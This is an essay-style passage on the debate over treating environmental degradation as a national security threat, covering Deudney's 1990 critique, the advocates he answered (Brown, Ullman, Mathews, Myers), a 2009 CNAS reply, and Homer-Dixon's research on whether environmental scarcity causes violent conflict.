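# The case against linking environmental degradation to national security

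## The call to redefine national security, 1977–1989

Environmental security is a loose group of ideas that treat environmental harm as a threat to states, people or ecosystems. It took shape in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, when a few writers proposed treating deforestation, soil loss and a warming climate as national security problems, alongside Soviet missiles. In 1990 the American political scientist Daniel Deudney published the best-known objection, "The Case against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security". Deudney took environmental decline seriously but thought that the habits and institutions built for organised violence were the wrong ones for dealing with it. Others answered that the meaning of "security", and the way governments provide it, can change when people apply the word to new things. The debate has since moved on to climate change and, in the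 2020s, to artificial intelligence.

### What the term covered, and what came with it

During the Cold War, national security in practice meant protecting a state, above all from the armed forces of other states. In a 1995 survey for the Wilson Center, Geoffrey and David Dabelko describe it as the effort to protect a population and its territory against organised force while pursuing the state's interests in competition with others. Officials and scholars separated "high politics", which meant military threats and responses, from "low politics", which included trade and the environment. Chalecki notes in *Environmental Security* that in this tradition the threat always came from outside.

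National security had once had a broader meaning. Just after 1945, American planners treated economic stability as a central part of security, and the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe, rested on that view. The military standoff with the Soviet Union then pushed it aside, according to a chapter in the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997). Concern about oil later restored some of the broader meaning. The Arab embargo of October 1973 showed Americans how much their energy supply depended on a few exporting countries, and in 1980 President Carter announced that the United States might use force to protect its oil imports from the Middle East. Hough (2026), in *Securitizing the Environment in Human Terms*, treats this "Carter Doctrine" as the most striking case of resource fears entering Cold War strategy. National security therefore already included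 natural resources, as things a state might fight over, before most of the environmental writers took up the subject.

Advocates wanted environmental problems to count as national security issues mostly because of what governments do for issues with that label. The Carnegie Endowment's *The New Security Thinking* (1998), a review of the North American literature, says that people tend to equate security with whatever deserves "the state's time, attention, and money". The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, dealt largely with military issues, and geopolitical calculation largely decided where American development aid went. Advocates could hope that an environmental problem labelled a security issue would get some of the same attention and money.

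Treating the environment as a national security issue would also move environmental policy closer to the president and further from public view. The president chairs the National Security Council, which sits in the White House, and sets the rules for classifying documents by executive order. In a 1991 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Deudney described the organisations that citizens entrust with national security as secretive, centralised and extremely hierarchical. Campaigners who want security funding for the environment could not easily avoid that secrecy and central control.

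The national security label has kept its appeal since the Cold War. Daniel Drezner argues in Foreign Affairs (2024) that, because of political interests and the structure of government, Washington easily adds issues to its national security list and rarely removes them. He sees this as a problem because a government that gives everything priority may miss a real danger.

### The proposals

Lester Brown, head of the Worldwatch Institute, a research group in Washington, made the first sustained environmental case in 1977 in the institute's Paper 14, *Redefining National Security*. The timing was partly due to the oil embargo and to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome. The report modelled population, industrial output, pollution, food and resource depletion under three scenarios, two of which ended in "overshoot and collapse". Brown attacked the assumption that the main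 threat to a nation comes from other nations (Dodds, 2017, *Summary of article on the Emergence of Environment as a Security Imperative*). He wrote that future insecurity might come less from relations between nations and more from the relationship between man and nature. In his later book *Building a Sustainable Society*, he argued that the military concept of national security grows less adequate as non-military threats grow.

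Brown had changed the source of the threat without defining very precisely what a threat was. Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor of international affairs, tried to do that in 1983 in *International Security*, a journal that defence specialists read. He defined a threat to national security as any action or series of events that could do one of two things: make life drastically worse for a country's people "over a relatively brief span of time", or seriously reduce the policy options of its government or of private people, groups and companies there.

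Neither half of this definition requires an enemy or an intent to harm. An earthquake qualifies, and a debt crisis might qualify under the second half. Ullman's examples included population growth in poor countries, competition for dwindling resources (especially fossil fuels), the strain that fast-growing cities put on fragile governments, and pressure for migration. His main reason for the change was that a government that watches only for military threats neglects dangers that may be worse. The Dabelkos add that he admitted it was intellectually hard to fit such dangers into the concept.

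Ullman's definition fits environmental harm less well than its reputation suggests. Soil erosion and the buildup of carbon dioxide take decades, but the first half of the definition requires harm within a brief span of time. The slowest and largest environmental problems therefore qualify only under the vaguer second half. Ullman later backed away from the wider usage. According to the Carnegie Endowment review, he wrote in 1995 that if "national security" covers every serious threat to a country, people will need another term for the threat from foreign armies. He now thought that using it for problems that a state's "organs of violence" can do nothing to solve "accomplishes nothing except obfuscation".

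In the 1980s, support grew for treating environmental degradation as a matter of national security, even among people with impeccable Cold War credentials. George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, wrote in 1985 of two supreme dangers, nuclear war and the effect of industrialisation and overpopulation on the world's natural resources. A single footnote in Homer-Dixon's *On the Threshold* (1991) lists at least six works on environment and security from 1989, including the three that people still cite most, by Mathews, Myers and Renner.

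The most influential of these calls was Jessica Tuchman Mathews's *Redefining Security* (1989), published in *Foreign Affairs*, where the foreign policy establishment would see it. Mathews had served on the staff of the National Security Council and was by then at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. She began with the 1970s, when the concept of national security was broadened to include international economics after it became clear that other countries' policies could affect the American economy. She argued that it now needed a similar broadening to include resources, the environment and population.

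Mathews wrote that environmental decline "occasionally" leads directly to conflict, mostly where countries must share scarce water, but that it usually weakens economic performance and, with it, political stability. She gave the example of the Philippines, where the government granted logging concessions of less than ten years. Because a forest takes 30 to 35 years to grow back, loggers had no reason to replant. Closed forest shrank from 17 million hectares early in the century to 1.2 million. Overfishing followed the same pattern, and Mathews held that such policies, together with rapid population growth, played a significant part in the economic decline that brought down Ferdinand Marcos. She similarly linked Haiti's stripped hillsides to the refugees leaving by boat.

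The other half of the article concerns global harms such as ozone loss and greenhouse warming. She argued that the problem here was national sovereignty itself, because no country can protect itself from what others do or fail to do. For example, Canada cannot keep acid rain out of its lakes without American help, and eighteen countries share the heavily polluted Mediterranean.

The Mediterranean illustrates what economists and political scientists call a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by leaving the effort to others, though all gain if all contribute. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that treating its sewage costs each of the eighteen countries 5 units, and that each country's treatment prevents 1 unit of damage to every country on the sea, including itself. A country that acts alone pays 5 to save itself 1. If all eighteen act, each pays 5 and saves 18, for a net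 gain of 13. But a country that does nothing while the other seventeen act saves 17 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is 4 units better off if it doesn't treat its sewage, so the sea stays dirty, even though every country would prefer to pay its 5 units and have a clean sea.

Treaties are the usual solution, provided they include a way to check who complies and a penalty or payment to keep members in. Mathews asked for such provisions: monitoring, enforcement and compensation. Habits of military competition make them harder to secure. A government that judges its gains relative to a rival's will see no benefit in a clean-up that leaves all eighteen countries 13 units better off, because none has gained more than the others.

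Mutual restraint is less relevant to some of Mathews's cases. Bangladesh cannot prevent its floods without Nepal and India, but those two countries would do much of the work upstream, while most of the benefit would fall downstream, so the case calls more for payment. The Philippine logging problem was a domestic failure that the government could have fixed by granting longer leases. An army is of little use in any of these cases. The four steps Mathews considered most urgent were an end to the production of chlorofluorocarbons (the chemicals that destroy ozone) by 2000, full support for an international plan for tropical forests, affordable contraception for everyone who wanted it, and an American energy policy that would raise output per unit of energy by about three per cent a year. She wanted the state to redefine its security and then act mainly through its diplomats, scientists and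 economic planners.

Norman Myers, a British ecologist, published "Environment and Security" in *Foreign Policy* the same spring and developed the idea in his book *Ultimate Security* (1993). He was much readier than Mathews to discuss fighting. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he expected environmental conflicts to dominate the coming years as the Cold War had dominated the previous four decades. His evidence included Philippine farmers whom the loss of topsoil had pushed towards the guerrillas, and a near clash between Britain and Iceland over fish. Yet Myers also held that security applies most at the level of the citizen, and that it amounts to human wellbeing: water, food, shelter, health and work. The Los Angeles Times reviewer complained in 1993 that the power-politics sense of security and the stewardship of resources do not blend, and that one of them would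 have to go.

Michael Renner contributed another Worldwatch paper, number 89, *National Security: The Economic and Environmental Dimensions*. By then, Brown's original idea had become something like a school of thought. The Dabelkos place Renner with Mathews and Myers among the writers who wanted a more holistic definition of security that moved away from competition between states and paid attention to levels above and below the state.

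### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that environmental degradation is a threat to national security can mean at least three things, and these writers often shifted between them.

The gravity claim is that environmental harm threatens people's wellbeing as seriously as war does. Brown's argument and the first half of Ullman's definition both rest on it. Doctors, ecologists and economists can test the claim, and the evidence on deaths supports it well. Hough puts the toll of pollution at over 10 million lives a year, compared with around 60,000 for war and terrorism. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defence planners, because much of their Cold War work was meant to prevent nuclear war, and a count of actual deaths leaves that danger out. Even heavily discounted, though, the figures show a very large problem.

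The war claim is that environmental decline causes armed conflict. Myers relied on it most. Mathews made a more hedged version, in which deforestation leads to violence through poverty and weak government. Both used the Philippines as an example but interpreted it differently. Myers argued that ruined soil fuelled an insurgency, while Mathews argued that ruinous resource policies helped bring down a dictator, which is instability but not war. Only historical evidence can settle this claim, and scholars have disputed that evidence since 1991.

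The urgency claim, the last of the three, is that calling the environment a security matter will win it attention and funds. This is a prediction about politics, and it could be true even if the other two claims were false. Ullman and Mathews had reason to find it attractive. Ullman complained that non-military dangers got less attention and fewer resources than military ones. Security language was also a possible substitute for a sudden shock. Mathews observed that the institution-building after 1945 had followed the shock of a world war, and that diffuse, long-term threats offer no such turning point.

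Someone can accept the gravity claim and reject the other two, which is roughly Deudney's position. The claims also point towards different remedies. If soil loss matters because it kills and impoverishes people, the remedy is to save the soil. If it matters to Washington because it may start a war, stronger borders or a rapid-reaction force might serve nearly as well, even if the soil kept eroding. Writers in the 1980s clearly wanted the first remedy, but the war claim was the one that matched the existing concerns of defence institutions.

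### Into Congress

Before any of these proposals, Maxwell Taylor, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had suggested adding experts on environmental factors to the National Security Council, according to *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a blog series from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank. By 1990 politicians with influence over spending had taken an interest. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee, proposed a "strategic environment initiative", a name that echoed the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's costly programme for shooting down Soviet missiles. Some of the country's wealthiest foundations were paying for conferences and research on environmental security.

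Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed spending $200 million on using military facilities for environmental monitoring and research, and Congress adopted the plan. Deudney cited it in 1991 as a sign that the new language had begun to shape budgets and organisations. The plan is real but modest evidence for the urgency claim. The sum was small by the standards of defence spending, and measuring environmental damage is much easier than getting farmers, loggers and power companies to stop causing it. The plan also did not depend on either of the other claims, because a senator could vote for it simply on the grounds that the armed forces already had facilities scientists could use.

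## Deudney's argument of 1990 and 1991

Daniel Deudney had once worked for Lester Brown, one of the people he was arguing against. In *Theory Talk #60*, an interview about his career, he recalls spending three and a half years as a congressional aide on energy policy and another three and a half as a researcher under Brown at the Worldwatch Institute, before leaving Washington for a doctorate at Princeton. He made his objection as an environmentalist. Traditional scholars of military affairs had a different complaint, which Hough, in *Ecological Security*, sums up as the view that non-military issues don't warrant being treated as security issues at all.

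Deudney published the full argument in the journal *Millennium* in the winter of 1990 and a shorter version, "Environmental Security: Muddled Thinking", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1991. He returned to his doubts about environmental wars a year later in *The Mirage of Eco-War*. In *Contested Grounds*, Deudney and Matthew (1999) placed his chapter "Environmental Security: A Critique" alongside contributions by people who disagreed with him, including one that argues for Pentagon involvement.

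In the 1990 article, Deudney argues that organised violence and environmental harm have too little in common for one idea to cover both, that borrowing the emotional force of nationalism for environmental ends may backfire, and that environmental decline is unlikely to cause wars between states. Other scholars soon disputed the last claim with historical cases.

Deudney grants that armies damage the environment. American forces stripped forests in Vietnam, nuclear weapons production left toxic and radioactive waste, and a large nuclear war might cause a "nuclear winter". Military budgets also take money that governments could spend on environmental restoration. He thinks these links are far too weak to make war and environmental damage a single problem, because most environmental damage has nothing to do with war and nobody can promise that money saved on weapons would be spent on restoration.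 He then sets out four differences between violence and environmental harm.

### Kind of threat

Deudney starts from how people use the word "security". Disease, ageing and accidents kill all the time, but people don't call them security threats. They call an earthquake or a hurricane a natural disaster. Richard Ullman wanted to count such events as security threats. Deudney replies that if everything that lowers wellbeing counts, "the term loses any analytical usefulness". He would keep "national security" for organised violence and use other terms, such as national interest or wellbeing, for the rest.

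Deudney sets violence apart because people who lose their lives can enjoy no other good. That is true, but cholera also kills people, so the reason doesn't single out violence. His remaining argument relies on ordinary usage, which changes over time. In January 2000 the UN Security Council met to discuss AIDS in Africa, which would have seemed odd to many readers of the *Bulletin* nine years earlier.

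Dyer (2001) takes the opposing view in *Environmental security and international relations*, arguing that a full conception of security has to cover whatever makes people feel insecure, which environmental change clearly does. But Dyer also acknowledges that adding the whole range of social welfare to security wouldn't help military planners, even if the bigger budget tempted them.

Deudney's point about kinds of threat therefore depends on a narrow definition of security, and anyone who defines security as wellbeing can reject it. The rest of his case is stronger because it rests on questions whose answers do not depend on the definition: whether pollution stops at borders, whether anyone intends it, and whether an army can stop it.

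### Scope and source

A military threat to national security comes from one group of people and falls on another, usually across a border. Environmental harm rarely follows this pattern. Deudney writes that few environmental problems afflict a single nation and that many spread regardless of borders. It is also often wrong to call the harm "international", because the people who cause it and the people who suffer it live in the same country. In the logging that Jessica Tuchman Mathews described, for example, the Philippine government granted the short concessions, and the Philippines suffered the economic damage.

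Dyer makes the related point that security thinking ordinarily assumes a hostile "other", and the environment can't be one because human activity is what threatens it. Governments can still accuse one another of damaging "their" national environment, but Dyer thinks a problem like climate change makes that territorial view impossible to maintain.

Deudney's generalisation has exceptions, some of them large. Climate change is both a national and an external threat to the Maldives, because it endangers the country's whole territory and nearly all the greenhouse gases responsible come from other countries. The generalisation fits the United States, which has its own factories and eroded farmland, much better than it fits a low-lying island country. Even so, the Maldivian armed forces can do nothing about the problem.

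### Intention

Violence between states is highly intentional. Governments mobilise organisations, buy weapons and fight for fairly definite aims. Deudney sees environmental damage as mostly a side effect of farming, manufacturing, driving and building. He allows a limited exception for deliberately altering the environment as a method of war.

Pollution is harder to call unintentional once people know about the harm. A company that kept making chlorofluorocarbons after chemists had linked them to ozone loss wasn't trying to damage the ozone layer, but it had good reason to know that it was doing so. Criminal lawyers distinguish purpose, which is acting in order to bring about a result, from knowledge, which is acting for some other reason while aware that the result will follow. Pollution that continues after the harm has been shown is intentional in the second sense. Deudney's wording allows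 for this, since he speaks of differing degrees of intention.

An enemy and a knowing polluter still differ in practice. An enemy wants the harm, or something it can get only through the harm, so it will look for another route if a defender blocks one. A polluter wants the product, such as electricity or a refrigerator, and most polluters will accept a cheaper way of making it without the pollution. Some do act more like adversaries by hiding evidence, lobbying against regulation and moving the plant to a country with weaker laws. The remedies for this are disclosure rules, fines and lawsuits. Knowledge of the harm changes how much blame a polluter deserves and strengthens the case for punishment, but it creates very little need for military action.

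Some military writers have tried to extend the idea of a threat to include harm without an enemy. *PLAN E*, published by the US Marine Corps University, bases its concept of a "hyperthreat" on the philosopher Timothy Morton's "hyperobject", a thing too large and spread out for anyone to perceive as a whole. The hyperthreat's destructive power is warlike but so diffuse that people struggle to see who is responsible for its "hostile actions". It is odd to call an action hostile if nobody can say whose it is. *PLAN E* comes close to conceding Deudney's point, though it keeps the military vocabulary.

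### Organisations

Citizens normally leave national security to specialists. Their taxes fund a professional force that uses expensive, highly specialised equipment and works at some distance from civilian life. Deudney adds that these professionals train to kill and destroy.

Environmental protection can't be delegated this way, because nearly everything people do contributes to the damage. Deudney lists house construction, farming techniques, waste treatment, factory design and land-use planning. Millions of people have to change how they do these things, and the armed forces can't make the changes for them. The professional outlook also differs. Deudney describes the ethos of environmental restoration as stewardship, meaning respectful care of plants, animals and land.

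This is hard to fault as a description of armies. It is less convincing about security institutions in general, because Deudney treats "national security" and "military organizations" as the same thing. Governments also pursue security through diplomats, weapons inspectors, coastguards and intelligence analysts. An inspector who checks compliance with an arms treaty has more in common with the staff of an environmental treaty than with infantry soldiers. Dyer mentions that the American Defense Intelligence Agency studied the spread of water hyacinth in Lake Victoria.

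Deudney's other work supports this objection. In Theory Talks he argues that states in the nuclear age can be secure only if they restrain one another through strong arms control, and he has spent much of his career defending political systems built on mutual limits. So he doesn't believe that security always depends on secrecy, hierarchy and superior force. His complaint is best read as a criticism of the national security institutions of 1990. Read that way, it has some force, because campaigners would have been dealing with those institutions. When Congress adopted Sam Nunn's environmental programme, the work went to military facilities.

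### Counting only the lead

Organisations also have habits of thought, and CNAS, summarising the 1990 article, describes a clash between two of them. Military balancing is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, while environmental politics is positive-sum, so all sides can gain. Military security thinking focuses on relative gains, meaning gains measured against a rival's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that when either of two neighbouring states cuts its pollution, it pays 6 and both states gain 4. If both cut, each gains 8, pays 6 and ends up 2 better off. If only one cuts, it pays 6, gains 4 and ends up 2 worse off, while its neighbour gains 4 and pays nothing.

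| What the states do | A's net gain | B's net gain | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only A cuts | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Only B cuts | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Neither cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each state cares about its own net gain, this is the Mediterranean problem with two countries. A treaty under which each cuts as long as the other does would give each state 2 instead of 0, and a penalty slightly above 2 would remove the temptation to cheat.

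Now suppose that A and B are military rivals and that each counts only its lead over the other. That lead is 0 whether both cut or neither does. The treaty that was worth 2 to each is now worth nothing to either, although the air would be just as clean. Cheating is also more attractive, because it turns a lead of 0 into a lead of 6, so the penalty would have to exceed 6 to prevent it.

Distrust makes the problem worse. If A believes there is a probability *p* that B will sign the treaty and then fail to cut, a state that cares about its own gain expects 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 2 − 4*p*, from signing and cutting. That is better than having no treaty as long as *p* is below one half. A state that cares only about its lead expects −6*p*, which is a loss if there is any chance of cheating.

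Few governments care only about their lead. If A adds its own gain and its lead together with equal weight, mutual cutting is still worth 2. But the outcome in which B cheats now counts as −8, so A expects 2 − 10*p* and will sign only if it puts the chance of cheating below one in five. This milder rivalry preserves the gain from cooperation but makes it much harder to reach.

The advocates of redefinition also disliked zero-sum thinking about security. Deligiannis (2010), in *The Evolution of Environment-Conflict Research*, reports that they complained that conventional definitions put too much weight on relative power and neglect threats that can leave everyone better or worse off. They hoped a new definition would weaken this way of thinking, while Deudney expected it to spread into environmental policy. Not all political theorists accept that security has to be zero-sum. Chalecki points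 out that in the liberal theory of international relations, one state's security doesn't automatically reduce another's, and states can become safer together by strengthening international institutions.

The illustration also depends on the two polluters being rivals. Most countries that share a river or a sea are not rivals, and Deudney himself observes that the hostile camps of world politics don't correspond to the causes of environmental damage. A security framing would probably do the most harm in the minority of cases where they do correspond, such as the United States and China over carbon dioxide.

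### Borrowing the emotions of war

Deudney understood why campaigners wanted to link the environment to national security. People respond to a threat to their nation with an urgency he called enviable, and will accept great personal sacrifice. In Theory Talks he compares the hope of using that urgency to William James's search, a century ago, for "a moral equivalent of war", a way of mobilising people as war does but for better ends. Americans have since declared war on poverty, cancer and drugs, and President Carter used James's phrase for his energy programme in 1977.

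Deudney's first doubt concerns the origins of national feeling. He quotes the historian Michael Howard, who observed that a nation's self-consciousness rests on its difference from other communities, that the incidents a group remembers best are usually conflicts with those communities, and that it is "very difficult to create national self-consciousness without a war". If Howard is right, a campaign that draws on national feeling may also bring out its less attractive parts.

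The feeling is also hard to sustain. People expect a crisis to be resolved, and a mobilised public soon loses patience. Soil conservation and energy saving depend on habits that last for decades, which alternating periods of alarm and inattention are unlikely to produce. Crash programmes are also often bad. Deudney's examples, all from the energy crisis of the 1970s, are the synfuels programme (a plan to make substitutes for imported oil from coal and shale), an "energy mobilization board" meant to speed up energy projects, and a "Byzantine" system of price controls.

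Three failures from a single crisis are a small sample. The same crisis also led Congress to set fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975, and these remained in force long after the queues at petrol stations had gone. Alarm can have lasting effects if legislators use it to pass a rule that works without continued enthusiasm. Deudney's warning applies best to policies that need the public to stay alarmed.

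Ozone is a better case for Deudney's side, though the argument comes from the political scientist Marc Levy. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports Levy's view that the security label might not make sense even for ozone depletion and catastrophic warming. The label would change neither the analysis nor the remedy, and it might make action harder by drawing attention to the costs. Levy suspected that the American response to ozone loss in the late 1980s was so effective partly because people saw it as a "public health and chemical hazard problem". The government could evidently move fast without calling the problem a security matter. However, ozone was an unusually easy case because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the public had little to give up.

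The last part of Deudney's argument about rhetoric is that the language of national security can direct blame abroad. National security thinking separates friends from foes, more sharply when nationalism is stronger. In environmental matters, Deudney wrote, the enemy is "we" and not "they". Citizens who come to see pollution as a threat to their nation may resent foreign pollution more than their own. Americans, in his example, could become far more concerned about deforestation in Brazil than about reversing centuries of deforestation in North America. That would raise tensions, make agreements harder to reach and distract people from problems they could solve at home. A government might even treat a neighbour's environmental decline as grounds for intervention, though he admitted this was an absurd extreme. He also thought states would be more likely to fight over resources and pollution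 if they saw them as security matters.

Brazil also shows how easily people can misplace the blame. Conca writes in his 1998 essay *The Environment-Security Trap* that the millions of rural poor who moved into the Amazon during the 1980s were largely farm workers from the south whom the mechanisation of export agriculture had forced off the land. Foreign customers for those exports were therefore partly responsible for the deforestation that alarmed them.

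Deudney gave no evidence that Americans were reacting this way. He was predicting the effects of nationalism, and his prediction is plausible but not certain. Foreigners are sometimes responsible, and blaming them does harm mainly when it replaces environmental work at home. Canadians had good reason to resent American acid rain, and their resentment gave their government a motive to press for the agreement that the two countries signed in 1991.

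### What he offered instead

Deudney advised environmentalists to use the arguments they already had. He wrote that ecological problems call into question the nation-state and its privileged position in world politics, so it made little sense to present them as another reason to support it. Environmentalism already drew on powerful motives, including human health, property values, beauty and concern for future generations. He thought this "green" outlook had a strong claim to become the "master metaphor" of post-industrial society, and that its supporters should develop and spread it.

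Property values fit poorly on that list. A homeowner who fights a waste dump to protect the price of her house may be content if the dump goes to the next town. Green motives can therefore be as parochial as national ones, which lead people to mind foreign pollution more than their own. Deudney also says much less than Mathews about the treaties and laws his alternative would lead to. The article is a strong warning to campaigners, but it contains little that a legislator could vote for.

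Deudney later made a more concrete proposal in Theory Talks, to "environmentalize security", which means letting knowledge of environmental harm change how states protect themselves. His main example is nuclear testing. Scientists didn't appreciate how much radioactive fallout a bomb could produce until the first hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s. They then found that living things concentrate some of the radioactive material, and mothers learned that their children's teeth were becoming radioactive. Deudney thinks this knowledge and the public protest that followed played a key role in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in the ocean and in space.

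Deudney makes a similar claim for the research on nuclear winter, which he believes played a significant part in ending the Cold War. That is a much bigger claim, and many other factors were also helping to end it by the late 1980s. Even the test ban had more than one cause, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had badly frightened both governments the year before. The treaty also left underground testing legal, and both sides continued it, so concern about fallout made the arms race cleaner but did not end it.

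The test ban complicates the argument about relative gains. The United States and the Soviet Union were deeply committed to their rivalry, yet they accepted a shared limit that gave neither an obvious lead. Deudney sees the ban as a case in which environmental knowledge reformed security policy from outside. Mathews could fairly reply that security officials had learned to deal with a shared environmental harm, which is roughly what she had hoped for.

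### The CNAS reply

In August 2009 CNAS published a short essay on Mathews and Deudney in which it firmly sided with Mathews. CNAS had a stake in the question because its Natural Security Program had taken its framework from the literature Deudney attacked.

The essay first disputes one of Deudney's supporting arguments. He had doubted that states would fight over resources, partly because modern industry could make almost anything from plentiful materials such as iron, aluminium and silicon. CNAS answers that many minerals in current military and civilian equipment have no easy substitute. A shortage of the metal indium might not start a war, but it could limit America's ability to operate its intelligence systems, a national security concern even by Deudney's restrictive standard. This correction about minerals is fair, but it has little bearing on environmental degradation, because an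 indium shortage is a procurement problem for the armed forces and could occur without any environmental damage.

CNAS also thought that Deudney's worry about military intervention was no longer persuasive, because the Iraq war had turned Americans and others against preventive war and an invasion to stop deforestation was unlikely. That was probably right in 2009, but public opinion can change within a few years, and it is weak protection against a danger that Deudney attributed to the nature of nationalism.

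CNAS objects mainly to Deudney's definition of national security. He assumed, it says, that states would always be best served by a definition centred on organised violence, an assumption that "should not go unquestioned". CNAS argues that the definition should change as the threats change. It notes that climate change had been a central issue in the 2008 presidential campaign and that Congress and the executive branch increasingly required the Defense Department to consider the environment in its strategy and daily operations, and it concludes that Mathews had won.

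CNAS is right that a country need not keep a definition of national security it inherited from the Cold War. Without that definition, Deudney's point about kinds of threat no longer holds. But he was less rigid about language than the CNAS essay suggests. In 1991 he called experiments with political vocabulary natural and encouraging, and noted that changes in language had accompanied the growth of democracy and the end of slavery. He doubted that institutions and feelings would change with the words. He wrote that nationalism and the war system have a long-established character that rhetoric is unlikely to redirect. The CNAS essay doesn't address this doubt, apart from its remarks on intervention.

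An article in the online publication E-International Relations points out that Deudney and his opponents both assume that calling something a security threat determines the response to it. Advocates think the label will bring priority and money. Sceptics think it will bring in the defence establishment or emergency measures outside normal politics, a danger that the Danish scholar Ole Wæver also warned about in the 1990s. The sceptics have less to fear if a government can declare an environmental security threat and then send engineers and treaty negotiators.

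To prove Deudney wrong, CNAS needed to point to a forest, a river or a treaty that the Pentagon's involvement had improved. The Pentagon's interest in the environment isn't enough, because Deudney never doubted that Washington could start calling the environment a national security issue, and by 1991 he was already describing this language as fashionable.

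## Does environmental decline cause war? The dispute since 1991

If environmental harm regularly started wars, the four differences between it and organised violence would matter much less. A defence ministry, whose job is to prepare for war, would have an ordinary reason to worry about soil and rivers. Deudney therefore had to answer the claim that environmental decline causes armed conflict. He thought the claim was weak, at least for wars between states. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, led the best-known research on the other side. The two men agreed about more than their reputations suggest, and Homer-Dixon thanked Deudney for comments on his first major article.

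### Why Deudney expected few resource wars

States have fought over resources. Hitler shaped his war aims partly to make Germany self-sufficient, and Japan, short of fuel and facing a tightening embargo, invaded Southeast Asia for oil, tin and rubber. Deudney thought three things had changed since then.

World trade had collapsed in the 1930s, so a country without oil had a reason to seize someone else's. By 1991 countries routinely bought what they lacked. Conquest had also become very difficult when the population resisted, as France found in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait for its oil, but Deudney considered this case exceptional because the world's fourth-largest military faced a tiny force guarding the third-largest oil reserves. He also argued that substitutes could replace scarce materials, which CNAS later disputed.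 He borrowed the phrase "age of substitutability" from H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg, and pointed out that the prices of most raw materials had been flat or falling for decades while world output grew.

These reasons apply best to goods that a country can import, such as oil and grain. It can't import a river or a stable climate, so Deudney also examined how environmental decline in particular might lead to war.

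Writers on environmental conflict most often predicted wars over water, as warming changed rainfall and river flow. Deudney thought that developing a shared river was more likely to bring countries together. Heavy use of a river requires dams and pipelines, which are costly and easy to attack, and an enemy can use a large dam as a weapon by breaching it. Neighbours who depend on such works are vulnerable to one another and have good reason to settle their disputes peacefully.

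In a second scenario, environmental decline lowers living standards, each group tries to push the losses onto others, and the upheaval brings to power authoritarian or revolutionary governments that are more willing to fight. Deudney doubted several of these steps. He argued that wealth depends more on saving and efficient production than on natural resources, as Japan shows, and that poorer people may be less willing to pay for an army. He quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that the conditions for military aggression are "full bellies, not empty ones". He also did not think the 1930s were a good guide, because rearmament then put idle factories to work, but if a shortage of resources is what holds an economy back, building tanks makes the shortage worse.

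Environmental decline might also weaken some states more than others, tempting stronger states to attack or declining ones to strike while they still can. Deudney replied that economic and military power were no longer closely linked. Germany and Japan had grown much richer since 1945 without any threat of war. He added that a country whose economy and society had collapsed would be among the least able to attack anyone. He cited Uganda under Idi Amin, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the advance of the Sahara as evidence that a regional disaster can leave the rest of the world largely undisturbed.

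Two of these examples, Uganda and Cambodia, are poor ones. Amin's army invaded Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzania overthrew him in response. Vietnam invaded Cambodia the same year, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, and China then attacked Vietnam. Both disasters ended in wars between states, and both regimes were able to fight their neighbours despite their countries' wretched condition. Deudney was right, however, that most of the world carried on as before.

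The remaining scenarios concern pollution. In one, a country pollutes another so heavily that the victim resorts to force. Deudney thought such cases rare, because most pollution harms people on both sides of a border and so creates potential allies in both countries. In the other, a group of countries tries to force a free rider into an agreement on ozone or warming. He admitted that this was hard to judge without historical examples, but thought that any country industrialised enough to matter would be a poor target for military pressure. This view has held up well, as large emitters have stayed outside climate agreements or left them without facing military threats.

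### Homer-Dixon's hypotheses and cases

In *On the Threshold*, Homer-Dixon set aside the question of what "security" means and asked only whether environmental change could contribute to "acute conflict", by which he meant conflict with a substantial probability of violence. He expected poor countries to suffer first, through lower farm output, economic decline, displaced people and disrupted institutions. These effects might cause three kinds of conflict. States might fight over a scarce resource, migration might set ethnic groups against each other, or people might rebel if they became poorer than they thought fair. Only the first kind is necessarily international, and he warned that security scholars would give it too much attention because it fitted their existing theories.

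A team of thirty researchers from ten countries then tested these ideas, with two detailed case studies for each. Homer-Dixon (1994), in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict*, reported that scarcities of renewable resources, such as cropland and forests, do not often cause wars between states. He examined twelve twentieth-century resource conflicts listed by the peace researcher Arthur Westing. Oil or minerals played a part in ten of them. Only two involved a renewable resource and neither oil nor minerals: the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras, and the Cod War between Britain and Iceland. Homer-Dixon discounted both, because the Soccer War grew out of the migration of landless Salvadoreans into Honduras and the Cod War involved very little violence.

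His explanation overlaps with Deudney's. A government can convert captured oil or iron into military strength fairly quickly, but captured forest takes much longer to convert. The countries that depend most on renewable resources also tend to be poor, which limits their ability to attack anyone.

Homer-Dixon made a partial exception for rivers. He thought war most likely where a downstream country depends heavily on a river, fears that its upstream neighbour will cut the flow, and believes it is strong enough to prevent this. In 1986, after thirty years of negotiating for water from Lesotho's mountains, South Africa gave decisive support to a coup there. Within months the two governments agreed on a huge water project. South Africa said it acted because Lesotho sheltered guerrillas of the African National Congress. Homer-Dixon accepted that this was a key motive and thought water was likely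 a second one.

The evidence for violence within states was stronger. Homer-Dixon's team estimated that migration from Bangladesh, largely caused by a land shortage, had added 12 to 17 million people to neighbouring parts of India. In the Assamese village of Nellie in 1983, members of the Lalung tribe killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in five hours. Homer-Dixon also lists causes that had little to do with land. Indian politicians encouraged the migrants in order to win their votes, and the Assamese already resented the use of Bengali as an official language under British rule.

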